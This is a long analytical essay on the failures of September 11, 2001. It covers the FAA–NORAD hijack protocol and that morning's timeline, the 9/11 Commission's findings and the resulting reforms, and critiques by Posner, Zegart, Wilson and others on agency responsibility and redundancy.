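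The FAA has a stronger claim to responsibility for this threat than it may seem, because its mandate already covered terrorism against air travelers and it didn't need to identify any hijackers to strengthen cockpit doors or change what it taught crews about hijackings. But it had no reason to think that hijackers might want to die, and the CIA, which was in the best position to supply one, had not studied the question.

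The agencies failed in different ways on the three leads and on the threat of suicide hijacking. Responsibility for Moussaoui overlapped. Officials at the FBI, the CIA, the FAA and the immigration service all knew of him, and each could assume that someone else was handling the case. Suicide hijacking fell into a gap, because nobody was responsible for working out how such an attack might happen and what to look for. The CIA began to address its part of this problem in July 2001, when its Counterterrorist Center created a branch for strategic assessments of terrorism. The center then had trouble finding about ten analysts to staff the branch, whose new chief reported for work on September 10.

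## The morning of September 11: how the FAA and NORAD worked together

Once the hijackers had boarded, the FAA and NORAD shared the job of stopping them. FAA controllers could track airliners on radar but had no way to force one down. NORAD had fighters and relied on the FAA to tell it when a plane was in trouble. FAA managers got the first warning through to the military by ignoring the written protocol for communication between the two organizations.

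### The hijack protocol

Jones (2011), in *The First 109 Minutes*, an official Air Force history, traces the protocol to an instruction that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in June 2001 and to FAA orders of that July. It had five steps:

1. The pilot told the air traffic controller about the hijacking, by radio or by setting the plane's transponder to the code 7500. (A transponder sends out a signal that gives a plane's identity and altitude.)
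2. The controller told a supervisor, and managers passed the news up to FAA headquarters in Washington.
3. The FAA's hijack coordinator, who was the head of its security office or a stand-in, asked the Pentagon's National Military Command Center for a fighter escort.
4. The command center asked the Office of the Secretary of Defense for approval.
5. If approval came, the order went down NORAD's chain of command to the sector that would send up the fighters.

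The escort fighters were only meant to fly five miles behind the hijacked plane, report anything unusual and help with search and rescue in an emergency. Jones quotes a base commander who remembered a joke that the fighters were really there for "plotting the wreckage". The protocol did not provide for an interception, and only the President or the secretary of defense could order an airliner shot down.

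The FAA and the military had last handled a hijacking together in February 1993, when a man with a starter's pistol forced a Lufthansa pilot to fly to New York. NORAD's northeastern sector learned of it from a news broadcast. Robert Marr, an officer there who commanded the sector by 2001, told the FAA to send a request up its chain of command. The White House at first opposed the sector's involvement, then agreed several hours later. Marr recalled that it took more than six hours to get a fighter behind the plane. That was soon enough because the plane had to cross an ocean and its own pilot was still flying it. The September 11 attacks, by contrast, lasted 109 minutes from the first takeover to the last crash.

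The 9/11 Commission found that the protocol made three assumptions, all of which were wrong on September 11: that controllers would be able to find the plane, that there would be time for the request to go up one chain of command and down another, and that the hijacking would take the traditional form rather than end in a deliberate crash.

### The forces and the warnings

NORAD had 14 fighters on alert in the United States, including four in the northeastern sector, which covered the routes of all four hijacked planes. Two were at Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod, 153 miles from New York City, and two were at Langley in southern Virginia. None of the seven alert sites was in the immediate New York or Washington area, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sept. 11, Minute by Minute*. Controllers in Boston tried to call an alert site in Atlantic City, unaware that the military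 had phased it out. Many other fighters were at bases around the country, but their units needed time to arm them and find crews.

The times in the table come from the 9/11 Commission. "Warning" means the time from when the military first learned of a hijacking to when the plane crashed.

| Flight | Likely takeover | FAA controllers suspect a hijacking | Northeastern sector hears | Crash | Warning |
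|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:14 | 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:46, World Trade Center, North Tower | 9 minutes |
| United 175 | 8:42–8:46 | 8:53 | 9:03 | 9:03, World Trade Center, South Tower | None |
| American 77 | 8:51–8:54 | About 9:20 | 9:34, but only that the plane was missing | 9:37, Pentagon | None |
| United 93 | 9:28 | 9:32 | 10:07 | 10:03, field in Pennsylvania | None |

### How the assumptions failed

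The hijackers turned off the transponders on three of the planes and changed the code on United 175. Without a transponder signal, a plane appears on radar as one unidentified blip among thousands. When the sector ordered the Otis fighters to take off at 8:46, the officer directing them complained that he didn't know where he was sending them, and they went to military airspace off Long Island to wait. The sector's radar operators could still work out the altitude of a plane without a transponder signal. Staff at the FAA's Boston Center were struggling to do the same, but Jones found that most of them didn't know the sector could do it.

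The FAA's Indianapolis Center lost track of American 77 at 8:56, and for the next eight minutes its screens did not show the radar returns that FAA equipment was picking up. The controllers had not heard about the other hijackings and decided that the plane had crashed. At 9:08 they asked an Air Force rescue unit at Langley to look for the wreckage. One minute later, NORAD's northeast sector, unaware that American 77 was missing, put the two fighters at the same base on alert for a possible flight to New York. Meanwhile American 77 had turned around, and it flew east toward Washington for 36 minutes without anyone noticing.

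The chain of approvals also took too long or never started. Boston Center knew by 8:25 that hijackers had taken American 11, and the news reached FAA headquarters by 8:32. Officials there began following the protocol but never called the Pentagon to ask for an escort. It is unclear who was acting as hijack coordinator, a role the FAA had not practiced. *Correspondent's Corner*, a blog by the former Commission staff member Miles Kara, notes that one official identified Lee Longmire as the acting coordinator, but Longmire's own account does not show that he knew he had the role.

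The delay was worst with United 93. FAA headquarters learned at 9:34 that the plane had been hijacked. Two minutes later, controllers in Cleveland asked the FAA's national command center in Herndon, Virginia, whether anyone had requested fighters, and offered to call a nearby base themselves. The command center replied that people well above them had to make that decision. At 9:49 the command center suggested to headquarters that somebody should decide within ten minutes, and was told that "everybody just left the room". Headquarters had still not asked the military for help when the plane crashed at 10:03.

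People expected a traditional hijacking, and this affected how they understood what they saw and heard. Even after hearing a hijacker's voice, most controllers thought American 11 would land at Kennedy Airport or head for Cuba. Many believed that its own pilot was still flying and was secretly holding down the microphone button so that controllers could listen. If everyone had followed the protocol perfectly, a fighter might have been five miles behind American 11 when it hit the tower.

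### A plane that did not exist

The FAA, the White House and the Pentagon each set up a conference call before 9:30 to coordinate the response, but none of the calls included the right officials from both the FAA and the Defense Department before 10:00. Top Pentagon officials relied on their department's own call, and NORAD asked three times whether the FAA had joined it. Operators trying to connect the FAA had equipment trouble and could not find secure phone numbers. The FAA representative who finally joined at 10:17 had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to decision-makers.

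At 9:21, more than half an hour after American 11 hit the North Tower, Boston Center told the northeastern sector that the plane was still in the air and heading for Washington. Boston had heard this from FAA headquarters, and the 9/11 Commission could not find the source of the report. The sector's crew commander ordered the Langley fighters to take off and get between the plane and the capital. Three took off at 9:30, one of them a spare armed only with a gun. They flew east over the Atlantic because the order had not given the target's location or distance, and the pilots followed a standard flight plan for getting clear of local traffic. They were about 150 miles from Washington when American 77 hit the Pentagon.

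Nobody had told the pilots why they were flying. When the lead pilot saw the Pentagon burning, he guessed that a Russian cruise missile fired from the sea had hit it. This was a natural guess, because his force prepared for attacks from outside the country.

The false report did lead the military to its first news of American 77. At 9:34 the sector called the FAA's Washington Center to ask about American 11, and a manager there mentioned that American 77 was missing too.

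Another false alarm shows what the system could do when a plane's transponder stayed on. Boston Center guessed that Delta 1989, a flight from Boston to Las Vegas, might also have been hijacked, because it was the same type of aircraft as the first two hijacked planes. According to Jones, the sector gave the flight the special tracking label for a hijacking and sent its position to NORAD, neither of which it did for any of the planes that were actually hijacked. The sector also arranged for fighters from Ohio and Michigan to meet the plane. The Delta crew were in no danger and landed in Cleveland.

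### The order to shoot

President Bush was in Florida that morning, and Vice President Cheney was in the shelter under the White House, where he reached the conference room at about 9:58. Both men remembered a call soon afterward in which Bush approved shooting down hijacked planes. The 9/11 Commission found no written record of this call, but the records it had were incomplete. Between 10:10 and 10:15, a military aide told Cheney that a plane was 80 miles away, and Cheney authorized fighters to engage it. He confirmed this with Bush by phone at 10:18. The plane was United 93, which had already crashed. The Secret Service had been getting reports from the FAA that seem to have been based on a display of the flight's projected path.

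Cheney's authorization reached the northeastern sector at 10:31 as an instant message. The sector's commander did not pass it on because he was unsure of its implications, and two of his officers were unsure what the pilots should do with it. The pilots from Langley had orders only to identify suspicious aircraft. At 10:39 Cheney told Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld that the pilots had the authorization and that he understood they had already "taken a couple of aircraft out", though neither was true.

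By then another group of fighters was taking off from Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington. The general commanding an Air National Guard wing there had heard secondhand that the Secret Service wanted planes in the air, and he called to offer his. A Secret Service agent relayed instructions from a colleague in the White House, who said they came from the Vice President. From 10:42 the general's pilots flew "weapons free", which left the decision to shoot to the lead pilot, while the other fighters circling Washington did not have permission to fire. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that NORAD headquarters or the Pentagon's command center knew about the Andrews fighters that morning.

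### What improvisation achieved

The military had nine minutes of warning about American 11 because people ignored the protocol. At 8:34 managers at Boston Center began calling the military directly. They reached the northeastern sector at 8:38, and other calls alerted the base at Otis, where two pilots started suiting up before any official order arrived. Marr then asked his superior, General Larry Arnold, for permission to send them up. Arnold told him to go ahead and said they would get the authority later. The fighters were in the air by 8:53, 15 minutes after the first call to the sector, whereas in 1993 it had taken six hours to get a fighter behind the Lufthansa plane.

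The FAA's greatest success was clearing the sky. At 9:25 its command center in Herndon stopped all takeoffs in the country while executives at headquarters were still discussing the idea. At 9:42 the center learned of the Pentagon crash, and its operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport. No one had ever given such an order. About 4,500 planes landed without incident.

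Sliney could act quickly because the FAA controlled civilian air traffic, its staff were already talking to the pilots, and the order applied to every plane, so nobody had to work out which ones were in danger. The order may have prevented further hijackings, although nobody has shown that any more were coming. But it only worked if pilots obeyed it, so it could not stop United 93, which had already been hijacked.

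An earlier warning might have helped United 93. At 9:07, 21 minutes before hijackers attacked its crew, Boston Center asked the FAA's command center in Herndon to have planes in the air tighten cockpit security. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that Herndon did so. Several FAA officials said that the airlines were responsible for warning their pilots, and one senior manager thought it was not the FAA's place to tell airlines what to say. The Commission rejected this because the law made the FAA responsible for the security of civil aviation, but it also found no sign that American Airlines had warned its crews. This gap was within aviation, between the FAA and the airlines. At 9:19, a United dispatcher, Ed Ballinger, began sending warnings to his 16 flights on his own initiative. His message reached United 93 at about 9:24. The pilot asked him to confirm it at 9:26, and the hijackers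 attacked at 9:28.

The passengers of United 93 stopped the hijackers. Relatives and friends had told them by phone about the World Trade Center, so they knew what the hijackers intended, which the fighter pilots over Washington did not. They attacked the cockpit at 9:57.

### The first official accounts

For almost three years the public had a different version of these events. NORAD published its own timeline a week after the attacks, and in May 2003 its officials testified that the FAA had reported the hijacking of United 93 at 9:16 and of American 77 at 9:24. Those times would have given the military 47 minutes to respond to United 93 and 14 minutes to respond to American 77. The officials also said that the Langley fighters had taken off to meet one or both of these planes, and that the military had been tracking United 93 and would have intercepted it.

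None of this was true. At 9:16 United 93 was flying normally, with its crew in control. The call at 9:24 was about American 11, which no longer existed and did not appear in any public timeline from the FAA or the Defense Department. The 9/11 Commission's staff worked out the real sequence from tapes, logs and radar data, and published it in June 2004 in *Improvising a Homeland Defense*. The Pentagon had conceded in March that its testimony was inaccurate.

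Some commissioners suspected deliberate deception. They considered asking the Justice Department for a criminal investigation, according to JURIST's *9/11 panel weighed asking DOJ to probe false official testimony* (2006), but instead referred the matter to the inspectors general of the Transportation and Defense departments. The Transportation Department's *Results of OIG Investigation of 9/11 Commission Staff Referral* (Zinser, 2006) reported no evidence that FAA officials had knowingly made false statements. An FAA executive had seen a 9:24 entry about an American Airlines plane in the sector's log and assumed it meant American 77, without checking the tail number, which was American 11's.

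Zinser was less forgiving about another error. The FAA had told the Commission that its Air Force liaison joined a conference call with the military "immediately" after the first crash, but she joined after the Pentagon was on fire. Three executives soon learned of the mistake and did not correct it. Zinser recommended that the FAA consider disciplining the two who still worked there.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Forensic Capabilities and Incident Reporting Related to Air Defense Actions* (2005) blamed the errors in the military's testimony on handwritten logs, poor recordings and a lack of interest in reconstructing the morning. Commanders were busy preparing for another attack and had moved the sector's historian to radar duty. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a spokesman for the office later said it had found no evidence that the testimony was knowingly false.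 Carelessness is a plausible explanation, though it is striking that the errors made the two agencies look better connected than they were.

The false timeline also led to misplaced criticism. A Slate article based on NORAD's early account argued that the fighters could have flown faster. This might have been a serious complaint if NORAD had had 14 minutes' notice. But flying faster would not have helped, because the pilots from Otis had no target and those from Langley were flying the wrong way.

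### Whether faster notice would have helped

In reply to such criticism, Arnold argued that even if fighters had reached the airliners, no one would have known what the hijackers intended. Jones adds that the Commission was probably right that following the protocol would not have improved the chances of an interception. Both arguments are good for the first plane but weaker for the last two.

If Boston Center had called the sector at 8:25, as soon as it was sure that American 11 had been hijacked, the Otis fighters would have taken off at about 8:40, given the pace of the real response. They would then have had to cover 153 miles in less than seven minutes, at over 1,300 miles an hour, toward a plane that nobody could find on radar. Even if the pilots had caught it, they would have had no reason to think it was about to hit a building. Intercepting United 175 was more feasible, since the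 fighters were already in the air when a controller first suspected a hijacking at 8:53. But the pilots still had no orders beyond following an airliner, and United 175 crashed ten minutes later.

After 9:03, anyone watching television could guess that hijackers might use a plane as a weapon. By then American 77 had been missing for seven minutes, and the Langley fighters were on alert by 9:09. If controllers in Indianapolis had known about the other hijackings and called the NORAD sector instead of a rescue unit, the fighters might have been near Washington by 9:37. The pilots would still have needed someone to tell them where the plane was and whether to shoot it down.

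United 93 is the strongest case for earlier notice. NORAD officials maintained that they would have shot it down before it reached Washington, but the 9/11 Commission replied, "We are not so sure." The Commission estimated that the plane would have arrived between 10:13 and 10:23. The sector heard about it at 10:07, which left six to 16 minutes to find it, get permission and reach it. A call from FAA headquarters at 9:34 would have left about 40 minutes or more, and the Langley fighters were over the city by about 10:00. But Cheney's permission to shoot took at least 16 minutes to reach the sector and never reached the Langley pilots. At 10:10 the sector had explicitly told them that they could not shoot.

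## The Commission's explanation, its remedies and its critics

Congress created the 9/11 Commission in November 2002, and its ten members published their report in July 2004. They sought to explain the years before the attacks as well as the morning itself, and they found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. They recommended putting someone in charge. Critics have disputed both the explanation and the remedy, and older theory casts doubt on whether a government is safest with a single responsible agency.

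### The four failures

The 9/11 Commission's idea of imagination included recognizing how serious a threat al Qaeda was, as well as thinking of an aircraft as a weapon, which several officials had done. The government had never settled whether al Qaeda was a nasty version of ordinary terrorism or something much worse. The group and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 2001. A National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the intelligence agencies, might have brought the disagreement into the open, but the agencies completed none on terrorism from 1998 until the attacks. The 1997 estimate mentioned bin Laden in only three sentences and did not mention al Qaeda. Even Clarke, in a note to Rice a week before the attacks, asked her to imagine hundreds of dead Americans rather than thousands.

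This uncertainty led to the failure of policy. Officials under both Clinton and Bush thought it practically inconceivable to invade Afghanistan, where al Qaeda had its sanctuary, and neither president gave the Defense Department the job of ending it. The Commission had some sympathy with these officials, since "it is hardest to mount a major effort while a problem still seems minor."

The agencies also tried to deal with al Qaeda using capabilities left over from the Cold War. The CIA had a small paramilitary force and did not seek a much larger one, partly because its head of operations remembered that covert action had got his service into trouble before. But the Commission found the most serious weaknesses in domestic agencies such as the FBI and the FAA.

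The failures of management occurred between agencies, and sometimes inside them. After the two future hijackers disappeared in Bangkok in January 2000, the head of the CIA's al Qaeda unit told his superiors that officials were still tracking the group, which had scattered to several countries. The Commission found no evidence that anyone was tracking it. The unit's head later recalled that he had not thought it was his job to direct what should be done.

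This last failure is one of ownership, because nobody had the duty to hold the case together. The failure of imagination is also partly one of ownership, because the CIA's Counterterrorist Center was supposed to warn of terrorist attacks, but its analysts' work dealt mostly with collecting intelligence. Capabilities correspond to capacity, the fourth part of the ownership test. Policy is different, because leaders have to decide a job is worth doing before they assign it. Even an agency with every legal power to pursue al Qaeda would have needed a president willing to fight in Afghanistan.

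### Who calls the play

The 9/11 commissioners regularly asked their witnesses, "Who is the quarterback?" In American football the quarterback calls the play, which gives every other player a role. *How to Do It?* (2004), the Commission's chapter on reorganizing the government, distinguishes cooperation from joint action. Agencies cooperate when one defines a problem and asks the others for help. They act jointly when people from several agencies define the problem together and then divide the work. In January 2000 the CIA treated the two travelers as a surveillance case in Asia, so it saw little reason to involve the FBI.

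In 2004 the Commission still could not identify anyone directing the agencies' combined work against terrorism. The CIA, the Defense Department, the FBI and the new Department of Homeland Security all had their own terrorism analysts or were hiring them, although a joint center set up in 2003 had primary responsibility for terrorism analysis. The White House's national security staff had grown by half, but it spent its time sifting each day's threats and coordinating operations. The Commission quoted the economist Thomas Schelling's old remark about Pearl Harbor that a government's surprise can include "responsibility so poorly defined or so ambiguously delegated that action gets lost."

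The Commission also wanted the government to assign people to imagine possible attacks as routine work. Clarke told the commissioners that his concern about aircraft came more from Tom Clancy's thrillers than from intelligence warnings, and a government can't rely on officials happening to read about a threat in fiction. The Commission's model was the method that intelligence agencies had developed after Pearl Harbor for anticipating surprise attacks. Analysts would apply it from the enemy's point of view, an approach known as red-team analysis. The Commission stressed that nobody had really tried the method on al Qaeda before 2001, except for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so it had not failed.

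### What Congress built

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, before the Commission started work. The department combined 22 agencies and about 200,000 employees, according to the Hoover Institution. Its first duty under the Homeland Security Act was to prevent terrorist attacks within the United States, but the act left investigating and prosecuting terrorism mainly to the FBI and other law enforcement agencies. The CIA and the FBI stayed outside the department, so it depended on them to identify the people it should stop.

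The department also had an intelligence office that was supposed to compare terrorist threats with the country's weak points, but in 2004 it could not yet combine information from the department's own Coast Guard and Secret Service. The department's leaders had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees of Congress. *The Disaster after 9/11*, an article in the journal *Homeland Security Affairs*, calls the department dysfunctional and says that many people see its poor connections to the intelligence agencies as its biggest failing.

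The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004 dealt with the Commission's two main proposals. One was to create a director of national intelligence, which people had proposed for decades to little effect, as Gordon Nathaniel Lederman notes in his study of the act. The director of central intelligence had been expected to run the CIA, manage the other intelligence agencies and brief the president, and the Commission thought no recent director had done all three well. The director also did not control the other agencies' money or most of their senior appointments.

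The Commission wanted the new director to have both powers. But the CIA and the Pentagon had long struggled over who should control intelligence, and *Evolution of Intel Reform*, an article published by the CIA, names that struggle as one of the influences on the final law. Under the compromise Congress passed, the director of national intelligence prepares the combined intelligence budget, but needs a department head's consent to move more than $150 million, or 5 percent of the department's intelligence money, out of that department in a year. The secretary of defense needs the director's agreement to nominate a head of the NSA, but the director cannot dismiss that person. The act also protected department heads' existing legal responsibilities.

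The other proposal was a National Counterterrorism Center, which would analyze terrorism and plan operations across all the agencies. In the Commission's example, the NSA finds that a suspected terrorist is traveling to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur. The center would work out who he was and where he might go next, then give the CIA tasks abroad, ask Homeland Security to watch the borders, bring in the FBI, and track the case. Each agency would still command its own people, and its head could take objections to the National Security Council and the president.

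Congress gave the center most of this role. The center can assign responsibilities to agencies, but the act forbids it to direct the operations that follow, a limit the Commission had accepted. Congress left out the Commission's proposal to give the center's head a say in who ran counterterrorism units elsewhere, including those at the CIA and the FBI. The Commission had wanted this so that the job would not come with "great nominal authority and little real power".

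| Body | What it was meant to own | What it received | What it did not receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | Protection of borders, transportation and infrastructure | 22 existing agencies | The CIA, the FBI or the lead in investigating terrorism |
| Director of national intelligence | Management of the intelligence agencies as a group | A budget role and a say in some appointments | Command of the agencies, or a free hand with their money |
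| National Counterterrorism Center | Analysis of international terrorism and planning against it | Intelligence from many agencies and the power to assign roles | Command of operations, or a say in who leads other agencies' units |

None of these bodies would pass the four-part test for terrorism as a whole. The center comes closest on duty and information, but other agencies hold the authority to act and most of the capacity. This is still an improvement on 2001, because someone is now responsible for noticing when the agencies' handling of a case has broken down.

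Camacho and Glicksman (2020), in *Differentiating Centralization and Coordination in National Intelligence after 9/11*, argue that reformers confused two choices: whether to put a power in a single agency or spread it among several, and whether the agencies that hold it work together or independently. The Commission blamed the attacks largely on agencies' failure to share what they knew, which is a lack of coordination. A government can fix that without merging agencies, and merging 22 of them into one department does not guarantee that they will share information.

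In *The 9/11 Commission Report: A Review Essay* (2004), Richard Falkenrath, a former deputy homeland security adviser in the Bush White House, praised the Commission's history of the attacks but argued that its recommendations did not follow from that history. He added that the Commission, in discussing the four failures, did not explain how different policies would have prevented the attacks or say which officials were responsible.

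### Posner on surprise

Richard Posner, a federal judge, made the most thorough case against the reorganization in his book *Preventing Surprise Attacks*. Anderson (2005), in *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks*, quotes the book's central paradox that a surprise attack is more likely to succeed when the attacker is weak and the attack looks unlikely to work. Posner argued that this is because the victim discounts such a danger and because there are far more possible attacks of this kind than promising attacks by strong enemies. A defender might be able to prepare for a rival army's few good options, but not for every unlikely attack that small groups could attempt.

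Posner concluded that there is a limit to what governments can do to prevent surprise attacks, and that the United States had probably already reached it. He called the Commission's plan "more likely to be a recipe for bureaucratic infighting" than an improvement. He thought a desire for unanimity and the election calendar had rushed both the Commission and Congress, and that the press had failed to examine the proposals properly. According to the Hoover Institution, which copublished the book, he also complained that the reformers exaggerated the benefits of centralizing control over intelligence.

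His paradox explains why Clarke, with tens of thousands of threats to consider, did not push harder on suicide hijackings. It is less persuasive about defenses such as strong cockpit doors, which work against hijackers with any motive. The paradox is also about predicting particular attacks, but the Commission blamed agencies in large part for failing to follow up on people they had already found.

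Posner also called domestic intelligence the weakest link in the American system and blamed the decision to entrust it to the FBI. William Odom, a former NSA director whom Anderson also quotes, said that FBI agents want arrests, convictions and credit, whereas intelligence officers want to follow a suspect secretly until he leads them to others. Odom argued that no reform could make one organization good at both kinds of work.

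The Commission considered and rejected a separate domestic intelligence agency. The FBI already had 28,000 employees, a network of informants and experience of working within the law, and a terrorism case in the United States quickly becomes a criminal case. A new agency would also have added another boundary where information could get lost. This is a good practical argument, but it depended on the FBI changing, and the commissioners admitted that the Bureau had announced such changes before and fallen short.

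Posner remained just as critical of the new director's office. A commentary from the think tank ISPU, *The Failed Intelligence Reorganization Needs Reorganizing*, quotes him calling it "a new bureaucracy layered on top of the intelligence community".

### Zegart on failure to adapt

If the surprise had been unavoidable, few useful recommendations could have been made beforehand. In *Spying Blind*, Zegart (2007) tested a similar idea by tracing what happened to the recommendations of the 12 major unclassified studies of American intelligence and counterterrorism published between 1991 and 2001. The studies made more than 500 recommendations, of which 340 concerned the intelligence agencies. Before the attacks, the government carried out 35 of those 340 and took no action on 268. Zegart found that the studies had addressed, without the benefit of hindsight, the same weaknesses that investigators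 identified after 2001.

She also counted 23 chances to disrupt the plot, 11 at the CIA and 12 at the FBI, and argued that the agencies missed all of them for organizational reasons. Their cultures resisted new tasks and technology, their promotion systems rewarded the wrong work, and their structure let nobody match money and staff to priorities. Her opening example is the failure to put Khalid al Mihdhar on a watchlist. The simplest explanation, she writes, is that the CIA had never been in the habit of watchlisting al Qaeda operatives. It had no formal watchlisting training, and one CIA employee told investigators that he did not think the task was the bin Laden unit's responsibility.

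Zegart gives three reasons why nobody had fixed such weaknesses in ten years. Organizations find it hard to change from within. Presidents, legislators and officials usually gain little personally from reforming agencies. And the American system divides power so widely that opponents can block a reform at many points. The same obstacles would probably hinder any reform passed after an attack. In May 2007 Zegart wrote that the worst deficiencies remained, and she told an audience at the Wilson Center that changing the structure would not be enough.

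Zegart does not claim that better agencies would certainly have stopped the attacks. Her figures weaken Posner's case by showing that officials knew about many of the problems, but they cannot show how much difference the other 305 recommendations would have made.

### Whether priority was the real problem

Other officials thought responsibility had been clear enough but that leaders had not treated terrorism as urgent. The FBI's record shows that an agency can have a formal duty and do little about it. The bureau was in charge of terrorism at home and had formally made it its top priority in 1998. Zegart reports that only 6 percent of FBI personnel were working on counterterrorism on September 11, and that new agents got more time for vacation than for counterterrorism training.

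The best evidence for this view comes from December 1999, when the government expected attacks around the millennium. Samuel Berger, then the national security advisor, met the heads of the main agencies at the White House every day for a month. The agencies, even the FBI, shared information freely, and no attack succeeded. Berger argued that a cabinet member who spends an hour a day on a problem goes back and pushes the department to act on it. Clarke said that if Rice had held such meetings in the summer of 2001, she would have brought out what FBI agents already knew.

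Zegart replies that the crucial success had little to do with the meetings. On December 14, 1999, a customs inspector named Diana Dean noticed a fidgety driver leaving a ferry from Canada. The driver, Ahmed Ressam, had explosives in his car and meant to blow up Los Angeles airport. Dean later said that nobody had told her to look for terrorists, and customs records show no heightened alert. The Commission also thought the alarm in Washington had played no part in the arrest.

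But this reply deals only with how officials got their first clue. Clarke wrote that the investigation of Ressam led to suspected terrorist cells in Montreal, Boston and New York, and high-level attention may well have helped with that. In August 2001 officials already had a first clue, because Moussaoui was in custody. Daily meetings might have led them to discuss his case alongside the search for Mihdhar. The Commission gave publicity as a further explanation for the millennium alert. Ressam's arrest was on the front pages, so local police and airport managers knew what to look for, whereas nearly all the warnings of 2001 were secret.

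Zegart's other example of the limits of leadership is Robert Mueller, who became FBI director a week before the attacks. He had political support, a sense of urgency and a clear wish to modernize the Bureau's computers, but by February 2005 the FBI had spent $170 million on an electronic case file system that did not work. The CIA later released part of an internal review that blamed George Tenet and two other senior officials for failures before the attacks. Zegart responded in a Los Angeles Times article, *We're still vulnerable*, that blaming a few leaders was comforting but wrong.

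The two explanations are more compatible than either side allowed. When no one is responsible for a threat, presidents and their advisers can temporarily make up for it by focusing on the threat and forcing agencies to share information and settle who does what. This is a poor permanent arrangement, because they can attend to only a few things every day and can hardly attend to a threat nobody has brought to them.

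### Why agencies turn down work

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson offered a reason why agencies leave some threats alone in the first place, which priority does not explain. Contrary to a common assumption, he found that agency leaders usually care more about autonomy, meaning the freedom to do their main job without rivals or interference, than about growing by taking over as much as they can. The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) describes the executives in Wilson's account as guarding their agency's turf and independence.

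A reader's review on Goodreads recounts some of Wilson's examples. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI for decades, resisted work on drugs and organized crime because he feared it would corrupt or distract his agents. The Army helped make the Air Force a separate service in 1947 so that its own fliers would not overwhelm the rest of the Army. Wilson also warned that agencies are too varied for one theory to cover them all, a point davekasten emphasizes in a longer review.

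Still, Wilson's argument fits several of the cases from before 2001. The NSA left calls into the United States to the FBI and so stayed out of domestic surveillance, where it could expect controversy. Preparing for a suicide hijacking would have been similarly unattractive to almost every agency, because it required help from other agencies and carried the risk of blame for a failure, while nobody would have noticed a success. Wilson's theory suggests that agencies will avoid such a job unless somebody makes them take it.

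This supports the Commission's wish to name an owner, but a law can assign a duty to an agency whose staff still regard it as a distraction from their real work. They may then do the minimum while every other agency considers the matter settled.

### The case for overlap

The Commission objected to "so much duplication of effort" in analyzing terrorism, mainly because the government had too few skilled analysts and linguists. Martin Landau, another political scientist, had defended duplication in a 1969 article. He began with a flight that made an emergency landing because of a rudder problem. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau argued that public agencies need backups too, and that an organization without overlap may look efficient but has nothing to fall back on when one part fails.

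Landau and Chisholm (1988) extended the argument in *The arrogance of optimism*, pointing out that a Boeing 747 carries three inertial navigation systems, while many organizations strip out everything that seems superfluous. They also wanted organizations to have independent experts who look for ways a plan could fail. This is close to what the Commission meant by routine imagination, except that Landau and Chisholm's experts would examine their own organization as well as the enemy.

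Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) explains that a process is more likely to fail when its parts depend on one another. If a process has 100 steps and each works 99 percent of the time, the whole works about 37 percent of the time. The hijack protocol of 2001 had five steps, and if each had worked 90 percent of the time, a request would have got through 59 percent of the time. Managers in Boston gave the warning a second route by calling the military directly.

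Two agencies can miss far fewer plots than one for the same reason. Suppose one agency misses 20 of every 100 plots. A second, equally good agency working independently would miss a fifth of those 20, so only 4 would get past both (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). A third such agency would reduce the number to less than one. McCormack's *Rechtin on Ultraquality* gives the same rule for machines, where the chance that every part fails is the product of the parts' individual chances of failure, provided that the failures are independent.

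Now suppose both agencies assume hijackers always want to bargain, and 10 of the 100 plots involve hijackers who don't, so both agencies miss all 10. If each agency still misses 20 plots, it misses another 10 of the remaining 90, or one in nine. About one of those 90 plots gets past both agencies (90 × 1/9 × 1/9 = 1.1), so the pair misses about 11 plots instead of 4. Adding more agencies with the same assumption could not bring the total below 10. If the assumption caused all 20 misses, the second agency would catch none of the plots the first missed.

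Mutual reliance can also cancel the benefit of a second agency. If each agency relaxes because the other is watching, and now misses 45 plots in 100, about 20 get past both (0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.20), which is no better than one careful agency would do. If each misses 60, 36 get past both, and the country would have been safer with one careful agency.

The political scientist Scott Sagan raised both problems in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article on whether more guards make nuclear plants safer. His third concern was that people who feel protected take greater risks. Farnam Street describes a backup that itself caused trouble, a safety device in a nuclear reactor that broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with increasing numbers of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three concerns.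 Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that these arguments show only that planners need to think carefully about the number of guards, and that extra guards could still bring a substantial benefit.

The agencies of 2001 had both problems. The FAA and NORAD each expected hijackers to make demands, and Tenet left the Moussaoui case to the FBI. The government therefore got little of the protection that would be expected under Landau's theory, even though several agencies were watching for threats.

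Overlap is also more useful for noticing a threat than for acting on it. A second analyst who disagrees with the first may catch a mistake, but two commanders who can each order a fighter to shoot may give contradictory orders or each wait for the other. A sensible arrangement would probably have several agencies looking for a threat on different assumptions and one agency with the duty to respond. The Commission's plan was strong on assigning responsibility for the response, but less clear about how to keep analysts in a single center from adopting the same assumptions.

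### A threat already known

The 2004 act did guard against that in one way, by requiring the director of national intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies did red-team analysis of their own reports where appropriate. But this review starts from existing reports, so it is better at correcting a judgment about a familiar danger than at finding a danger nobody has written about.

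The reforms as a whole have the same limitation. Congress built the National Counterterrorism Center around international terrorism and made preventing terrorist attacks Homeland Security's first duty. The Commission suggested further intelligence centers for subjects such as weapons proliferation, crime and narcotics, and China, all of which had worried officials for years. To show how the counterterrorism center would handle a case, it used an example that closely resembled the journey Mihdhar and Hazmi had made in January 2000.

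The Commission came closest to assigning the search for new threats when it recommended that the Department of Homeland Security and its oversight committees regularly assess "the types of threats the country faces". This would give the department a duty to look for new threats, but would not settle who should act on one that was neither terrorism nor otherwise within an existing agency's mandate.

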